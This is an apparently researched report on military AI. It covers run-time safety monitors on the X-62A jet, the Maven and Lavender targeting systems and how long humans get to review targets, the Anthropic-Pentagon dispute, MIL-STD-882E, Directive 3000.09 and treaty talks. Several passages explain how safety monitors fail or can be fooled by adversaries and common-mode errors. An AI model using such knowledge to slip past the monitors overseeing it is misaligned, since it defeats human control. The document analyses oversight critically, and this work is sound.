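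In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to an officer at the test school, in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the test team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

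Edwards Air Force Base reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The 21 may include some of the December flights, so adding the two counts could count some flights twice. Breaking Defense reports that the team put fail-safes in place and that, according to a DARPA video, the AI never violated human norms for safe flight. Public accounts don't appear to report how often the fail-safes altered the AI's commands, so it is hard to tell whether the AI flew safely by itself or the safety software kept correcting it.

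Even 21 flights without a dangerous failure would prove little about rare failures. If 13% of flights produced such a failure, 21 flights would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. Commercial aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours. The software also kept changing, so the early flights partly tested a different version. A monitor that engineers can verify separately from the AI would help with both problems.

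The best-documented test of a monitor on the X-62A supervised a person. Over five flights in September 2024, a test pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues had designed a monitor that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

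The value of λ is close to 0 when the jet is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit, so the system takes control from the pilot gradually. In one test, the jet stayed within the permitted altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above it and then descend below it. The jet also stayed out of forbidden airspace, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it.

The monitor passed all 14 test points, but g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit as control shifted between pilot and monitor. In some tests it lost speed quickly, and the engineers suggested adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow. A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has thought to give it. (Singletary runs a company that develops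 such safety systems.)

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, which is a virtual boundary. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, so it would avoid the ground and might cross the boundary. That choice is easy on a test range, but if the boundary were a hostile country's border, saving the aircraft could cause an international incident. A design that handles both limits together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the boundary, but it would cost more and take longer to build.

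### Limits that a monitor cannot measure

ExecutiveGov (2024) reports that Bill Gray, the test school's chief pilot, said every lesson from the X-62A applies to any task an autonomous system might perform. He is probably right about testing methods, because starting with easy manoeuvres and giving software control in stages makes sense for almost any machine. But run-time assurance transfers poorly to target-selection software, because an aircraft can measure on board whether it is about to hit the ground, but not whether a target is lawful.

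Engineers can write the limit as an inequality that software checks many times a second, using a map of the ground and the jet's own instruments. But no instrument measures whether a man carrying a tube is a soldier, whether he is trying to surrender, or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. A camera records shapes and heat, so a person or software has to infer the rest.

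A second learned model acting as the monitor might catch some errors, but engineers could not verify it the way they verify a terrain check. If both models learned from similar images, they might also make the same mistakes, a common-mode failure. An enemy can also try to fool the monitor, a problem that terrain does not pose.

A safe backup action is also harder to choose for weapons than for jets. Pulling up is nearly always safe for a jet that is about to crash. Breaking off an attack is often safe for a drone searching for targets, but an air-defence battery that holds fire may let a missile through. Run-time assurance therefore suits weapons that can abandon an attack better than weapons that must stop an incoming one within seconds.

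A monitor can still enforce useful limits on a weapon. It can keep a drone inside a permitted area, stop it from firing after a set time, cap the number of shots, or cancel an attack when the radio link fails. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) urges the Pentagon to turn broad principles for responsible AI into measures that testers can assess, and these limits are easy to test. They reduce the number of people a mistake can harm, but they don't identify anyone, so they would not prevent an attack on a bus full of civilians that drove into the permitted area at the permitted time.

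## AI that helps choose targets

No instrument can measure whether a target is lawful, so militaries that use AI to find targets rely on people to check its suggestions. The main American example, the Maven Smart System, gathers images and intelligence on one screen, marks possible targets and helps users strike them. Israeli officers have described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Both systems reportedly include human review, but a reviewer can do little to check a target without time to examine it and evidence from outside the system.

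### From image to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system's steps, each of which allows a different kind of error. The system takes in data from many sources, which numbered 179 at US Central Command in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result.

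| Step | How an error can enter | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and intelligence files supply data | A file is years out of date or gives the wrong coordinates | The analysts who maintain the file |
| Computer vision labels an object | The model mistakes a tractor for a tank | The analyst who checks the label |
| Staff accept the object as a target | The label is right, but the building has a new use or civilians are nearby | An analyst with other sources, or a legal adviser |
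| Software ranks the available weapons | Data about nearby friendly forces or civilians are missing | The officer who chooses the weapon |
| A commander approves the strike | The commander sees a summary that repeats an earlier mistake | Someone who goes back to the original evidence |
| Sensors record the result | Staff count a strike on the wrong building as a success | Investigators, after the harm is done |

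Several people may approve a strike without providing independent checks, because an error in a database they all rely on can defeat every check at once (a common-mode failure). If an old file lists a building as a barracks, the analyst, the weapons planner and the commander can all do their jobs correctly and still approve an attack on a building that is now used for something else.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. A single system avoids copying errors but also removes occasions when someone might have rechecked the evidence.

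Language models came later, and in November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Such a model can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. It can also write a fluent summary that leaves out the doubts an analyst recorded in the original report.

### What the accuracy figures measure

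The public accuracy figures for Maven come from the press, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released any. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow.

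These figures are old, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the corps' 2023–24 exercises, though it gives no new accuracy rate. The drop in accuracy in snow still shows how much a single percentage depends on where the testers took their pictures. ARI, an American group that advocates AI regulation, says that a model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, would do poorly on the landscapes of Russia or Germany.

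A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between different errors. A model that recognises 60% of tanks misses 40%, but that figure doesn't measure how many tractors the model labels as tanks. Missed tanks matter to the soldiers facing them, but mislabelling tractors is the greater danger to civilians.

In the corps' exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is strong evidence that Maven saves labour, but it doesn't show how often either cell chose the wrong target.

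### Lavender and the 20-second check

The main account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software used surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

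According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Two said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says analysts must examine each target independently. No outside investigator appears to have had access to the system's records, so the 90% figure and the 20-second check depend on the officers' testimony.

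If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Checking for a man's voice or face would remove some women, but it would miss every man the software had wrongly marked. The 90% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the training data had included civil defence workers.

Lavender's suggestions are harder to check than Maven's. An analyst can see from a picture whether the yellow box contains a tank. Membership of an armed group isn't visible, so a reviewer must check the phone records or other intelligence behind the score, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

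### How many seconds does each target get?

The time available for review follows from the number of reviewers and the number of targets:

*seconds per target = reviewers × seconds each works ÷ suggested targets*

The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven raises the number of targets from 100 a day to 5,000. CSIS also draws on Manson, citing an anonymous official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Together these would produce the same fiftyfold increase.

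If 20 people, as many as in the exercise cell, each spent eight hours a day reviewing targets, they would have 576,000 seconds a day between them. The real cell would have had less time, because some of its members would have had other work.

| Suggested targets a day | One review of each | Each review, if half the targets need a second | First review, if half also need a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
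| 100 | 96 minutes | 64 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 115 seconds | 77 seconds | No time left |

Sending half the targets back for a second review of the same length cuts the time available for each review by a third. A fixed ten-minute check is more realistic, since a reviewer has to open the original files. At 5,000 targets a day, checking half of them would take 417 hours, and the cell has 160. It would need at least 33 more people to do these checks, even with no time spent on first reviews.

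More suggestions also mean more mistakes, even if neither the software nor the reviewers get worse. Suppose 10% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They would let through two wrong targets a day if they reviewed 100 suggestions, and 100 if they reviewed 5,000. To get back down to two, they would have to catch 99.6% of the errors, with a fiftieth of the time for each target.

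ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. The rule would apply just before an attack, so it would not replace an earlier review of the target. It would achieve almost nothing as a standard for that earlier review, because one person could review 5,000 targets in seven hours at five seconds each.

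A staff shortage doesn't fully explain a 20-second check. In 39 working days, twenty officers could have spent ten minutes on each of Lavender's 37,000 names. Commanders who want targets sooner can assign more reviewers or attack fewer targets.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

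People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected whether they switched their answers.

This result should worry an army that gives its targeting staff a short introduction to AI, because people who know a little about AI might trust it more than people who know nothing. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with no lives at stake. Trained analysts might do better, or they might do worse after months with a system that is usually right, as Hawley found with Patriot crews.

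Another difference is that participants in the experiment made their own judgement before they saw any advice, whereas a Maven analyst looking at a yellow box has already seen the software's assessment. Commanders could test how much this affects analysts' judgement by hiding the labels from some reviewers, or by adding known false targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers approve. These tests would be better evidence of how much control humans have than a rule that somebody must click "approve".

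### The Iran war and the school in Minab

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as were possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that his forces were using a "variety" of AI tools to sift data and that humans always made the final decision. He did not name Maven, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

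On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed scores of children. The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

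Military Times, citing a Semafor report, says former military officials blamed humans, not AI, because people had given Maven outdated data that other people had compiled. No public evidence shows that a computer-vision model or Claude selected the school. Better image recognition might therefore have made no difference, unless someone had used it to compare the old file with a recent picture.

The software may even have displayed a warning. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the people in the loop had the information they needed but ignored it to act faster.

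An alert is a weak safeguard because a busy person can dismiss it. A stronger design would block any strike based on an expired file until an analyst had recorded a new check. Such a lock is dangerous for an air-defence battery with seconds to fire, but delaying a strike on a fixed site that poses no immediate threat usually does little harm. Spending ten minutes checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have occupied 21 analysts for one eight-hour shift, although some checks would also have needed new images.

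Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. In July, campaigners were still pressing the US government to release the investigation's findings.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The day before the strike on Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic, whose language model, Claude, was part of Maven. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

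The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out evidence from both sides, which worried about different kinds of reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. Language models can behave in ways their trainers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

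Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company added new data. The court found little to support this. Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, installed models did not change, and the department tested each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

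Hegseth responded less fully to Anthropic's own concern. He called the company's worries "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

The department held that the law and military commanders should set the limits, because a private company answers to neither voters nor the chain of command. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A commander facing a missile attack could not wait for that call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, and Amodei accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions.

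Anthropic argued that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the customer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. However, the contract was a weak safeguard because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the military used Claude. The limits therefore depended on the department keeping its word.

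Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the state should keep control of military decisions. They say a supplier can influence these decisions through refusals, updates or the threat of withdrawal, even if it means no harm. They want governments to own the rules, records and approval steps around a model, and to be able to replace the model itself. They also say that a model's output should never directly trigger an attack. This is similar to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, except that the state would impose the limit and could remove it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the bills before Congress are attempts to write such limits into public rules.

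### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and set aside the first designation. The relevant law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The judge noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a contract.

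On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind it covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority did not think the law required a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the military cannot keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, because she thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Her reading fits the law better, because the law lists sabotage and malicious functions, but the majority is right that buyers of AI depend on a supplier's later choices.

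Neither the two rulings nor replacing Claude has settled whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that in September Michael praised the newer models from OpenAI and xAI because users liked them and found Grok, xAI's model, fast. Michael gave no error rates, but he said that relying on one model had been a mistake, which is a sound engineering lesson whatever the merits of the dispute.

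It is unclear when the military stopped using Claude for targeting. Michael said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran (cited in 吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Pentagon officials confirmed that month that they had stopped using Anthropic's products.

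The second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

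## Rules for building, testing and approving autonomous weapons

Anthropic could write limits into a contract, but it could not check whether the military followed them. Public rules may be stronger, because officials can refuse to buy or field a weapon that breaks them. The United States has an engineering standard for finding and reducing hazards, and a policy directive on who must approve an autonomous weapon. Members of Congress want to turn parts of the directive into law, and diplomats in Geneva disagree about whether to write a treaty.

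### Grading a hazard

American weapon programmes assess possible accidents under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012). Engineers first grade how bad an accident could be. A death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million is catastrophic. A permanent partial disability, three people in hospital or a loss of at least $1 million is critical. An injury that makes someone miss a day's work is marginal, and anything less is negligible. Engineers then grade how likely the accident is during the life of one item, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. The two grades together determine the level of risk.

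| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The worst severity category has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one driver gets the same grade as one that destroys an airliner or starts a war.

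The matrix works for parts such as bolts, because a manufacturer can count how often they break. Software has no comparable record, since each program is written for its own job, and the standard tells engineers not to rely on a failure probability for it. Instead, they assess how much the software can do before a person or another device can stop it, and assign it a software control category from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no effect on safety). The category and the severity together determine a criticality index, which sets the "level of rigor", meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs.

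### Classifying one drone function

A hypothetical one-way attack drone circles over countryside, looks for truck-mounted air-defence radars, and dives on one when its software recognises it. The hazard is that it dives on a civilian lorry instead. The driver would probably die, so the severity is catastrophic. The control category depends on what the operator can do.

| Design | Control category | Criticality index | Required work |
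|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the dive | 1 | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| There is time to call off the dive through an independent safety mechanism | 2 | 1 | The same |
| The operator must approve the dive, with redundant information and independent protection against faults | 3 | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |

Having a human on the loop does not reduce the engineers' work. They can skip the code analysis if a human is in the loop, but only if that operator has another source of information. Seeing only the drone's own camera feed is not enough.

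If the designers choose the second version and skip any of the required work, the programme manager must record a high risk, then either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

The designers must also try to reduce the hazard, starting with the most effective measures. They could remove it by replacing the warhead with a radio jammer. Failing that, they could fit a smaller warhead or add a device that cancels the dive when the radio link drops. Warnings to the operator come next, and training and written procedures come last. For a hazard that can kill, the standard advises against relying on training and procedures alone.

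Finally, the engineers verify that the measures work, and an official with the necessary authority accepts the remaining risk. If that risk is serious or high, a representative of the people who will use the drone must also agree.

Engineers who judged the remaining chance of a wrong attack "remote" would record the risk as serious. To lower it to medium, they would have to show that the chance was below one in a million. Each drone attacks only once, so they can count test attacks. To show this with 95% confidence from testing alone, they would need about three million test attacks (3 ÷ 0.000001) without a mistake. No programme could afford that, so the standard prescribes an amount of work for software instead of a measured failure rate.

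### Where a learned model breaks the method

The standard's definition of software includes computer data, so it covers the numbers that make up a learned model. But the required analysis depends on a person being able to read the software and find the mistake. The drone's code mostly multiplies and adds, so an engineer could check every line, find no error, and still not know whether the model would mistake a lorry carrying scaffolding for a radar. The requirements are no easier to analyse, because a learned model has no complete specification.

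*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that formal methods would have to cover data lineage, the history of the data behind a model, as well as the system's design. For the drone, engineers would have to ask where the training pictures came from, who labelled them, and whether any showed lorries with scaffolding.

Test results hold only for conditions like those in the test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore treats monitoring in service as part of the safety case, to check that the designers' assumptions remain true. An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. It might stop a drone from attacking in snow if all the training pictures showed summer. It would help less if the model misclassified a lorry as a radar with high confidence on an ordinary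 sunny day.

Retraining can also change the drone's behaviour everywhere without changing a line of code.

The standard has had one update since 2012, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists that version, dated 27 September 2023, as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon safety officials, say in their briefing *MIL-STD-882E* that the change was part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. By then, a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Pentagon was considering whether to revise it as MIL-STD-882F or adopt a standard from outside government. A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, an American defence industry association, had pointed out that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. No new edition appears to have come out. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued rules for one of its test centres that still cite Change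 1 but are stricter in treating serious software risks as high.

### Directive 3000.09

The standard helps engineers grade the drone, but the decision about whether the United States should build it falls under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander might exercise judgement by approving each dive, or by choosing the area and time and then letting the drone find and attack targets on its own.

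Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the experiment on automation bias, presented the 2023 text for the Pentagon. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that it only sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

Under those requirements, testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The order to ready the Patriot launchers blurred that distinction in 2003. The weapon must finish its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing.

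The stop-or-ask rule is a fail-safe. Like run-time assurance, it works best for limits the drone can measure, such as time and area. If the enemy jams the radio, the drone cannot ask, so it has to stop.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The process starts again if the weapon's algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

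Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review but must still undergo the testing. One exemption covers weapons that select and attack objects, under an operator's supervision, to defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit this exemption. The exemption makes military sense because operators of these weapons have the least time to approve targets, but that time pressure also makes the weapons prone to shooting down friendly aircraft.

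The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons. Maven finds targets and helps staff plan strikes, but other equipment fires the missile, so Maven's software may never face a senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tightening the existing definitions, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's proposal would do more to address the errors described in Maven's targeting process, but reviewers would have to decide where such a system ends, including whether a database of old building files is part of it.

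### A rewrite and a smaller test office

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would protect them if the new text shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

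The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and no replacement for the 2023 text appears to be public.

The office that oversees much of the testing has also shrunk. Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for the largest programmes, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes a "new sense of urgency" driven by Hegseth's reforms of how the military buys weapons. The individual services still run their own trials, but fewer people outside the services can now check whether those trials are demanding enough.

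Programmes already appeared to be falling short. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by GAO. Officials told GAO's auditors that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition.

### Does the buying process check for human oversight?

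Much military AI reaches users through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a Pentagon purchasing process designed for fast, repeated software releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical conventional one through the pathway's planning phase. For each document or decision required of staff, they recorded whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support.

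The pathway handled frequent releases and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's history, noticing when performance declines, or deciding when to retrain. Guidance on human oversight is mostly in supplementary documents, not in the ones staff must complete to move a programme forward. A programme office can therefore complete the required documents without settling who will oversee the system, and offices may interpret the supplementary guidance differently.

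This was a study of documents, so it cannot show how often offices leave oversight out in practice. A conscientious office could find the guidance and follow it. The researchers propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with these checks built into the standard documents. That seems likely to take little work, since most of the guidance already exists.

### The Coons-Reed bill

The directive will last only as long as the Pentagon supports it. In June 2026, Senator Chris Coons's office published the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill he is sponsoring with Senator Jack Reed. It would put many of the directive's requirements into law and require personnel to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently once they are in use.

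The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on the danger they pose if they fail. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. Both levels go through the same reviews, and the bill does not set a different amount of human judgement for each. The invented drone would clearly be Level 2, but its designers still would not know whether an operator had to approve each dive.

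| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research |
| Approval before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The under secretary for research, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
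| Supervised defence against urgent attacks | Skips senior review in certain roles, but testing rules apply | Exempt from the bill's review and testing duties |
| Who can change the rule | The Pentagon | Congress |

The bill is weaker than the directive in some places. Fewer officials have to agree, and a "substantially similar" variant of an approved weapon counts as approved, so a retrained model might not need a new review, though separate testing requirements would still apply to software changes. The exemption for defensive weapons is also broader, because it isn't limited to occupied bases and crewed vehicles. One clause lets the under secretary "temporarily" waive an updated legal review for more than one year during a conflict, which looks like a drafting mistake.

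It is stronger in other respects. It forbids using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The Pentagon could still field a weapon that nobody watches continuously, but only if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

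The bill does not appear to have become law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports some progress in the Senate, but any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Congress has already enacted a narrower measure, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, on notification of waivers under the directive. These notices inform legislators of waivers but do not give them the power to block them.

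### Geneva and the case for a treaty

The United States has promoted similar principles abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023 and more than 50 governments have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should test military AI rigorously for its defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by deactivating the system. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects whether governments follow it.

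Talks on firmer rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have been working on the elements of an "instrument", a term that leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. They continued this work at their review conference in November 2026 but did not settle that question. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

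Austria, Pakistan and many other states want binding rules. They argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and that when it kills the wrong person, it may be hard to assign responsibility among the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer. They also fear an arms race in which each side removes human checks because its rival might. Many of them favour banning autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control and regulating the rest. NSPM-11 helps their case by showing how quickly a government can reopen its own voluntary rules.

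The United States, Russia and India have resisted a binding treaty. They mainly argue that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon is used. American officials add that autonomy may make some weapons more accurate, so a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. India has called a treaty premature while the technology and its definitions are unsettled. Opponents can also point out that a treaty would be hard to verify. An inspector can count drones but cannot tell from the outside whether they need an operator's approval to attack, and a software update could quickly add or remove that requirement.

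Existing law covers an attack on the wrong target, but it does not specify how much testing a weapon needs before it is used. Compliance with rules about software is hard to verify. A ban on a whole class of weapon, such as drones that hunt people and cannot be controlled remotely, would be easier to verify because investigators can examine wreckage and captured weapons. Governments that want such a ban could negotiate it outside the Geneva process, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, though the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

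### What the rules can enforce

Rules work best on what an outsider can check before a weapon enters service. Officials can withhold a signature until a test report exists, and a tester can fly a drone to the edge of its permitted area to see whether it turns back. Even these checks need someone to insist on them. MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor only when the contract requires it, and if the contract names no specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

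Human judgement is much harder to enforce. A reviewer can confirm that the drone has an abort button and that trained operators know how to use it, but not that a tired operator watching six drones will notice the lorry. After the weapon enters service, logs could provide some evidence by recording how long operators took over each decision and how often they refused. If they approved 2,000 attacks in a row at four seconds each, their supervision would probably be a formality.

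Testing also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on the results, as the neglected IFF problems before the Patriot losses of 2003 showed.

### Does strict testing cost lives?

The Pentagon's leaders see delay as the greater danger. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force who rejected "slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. Its organisers aim to have it operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones she lists cover staffing, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

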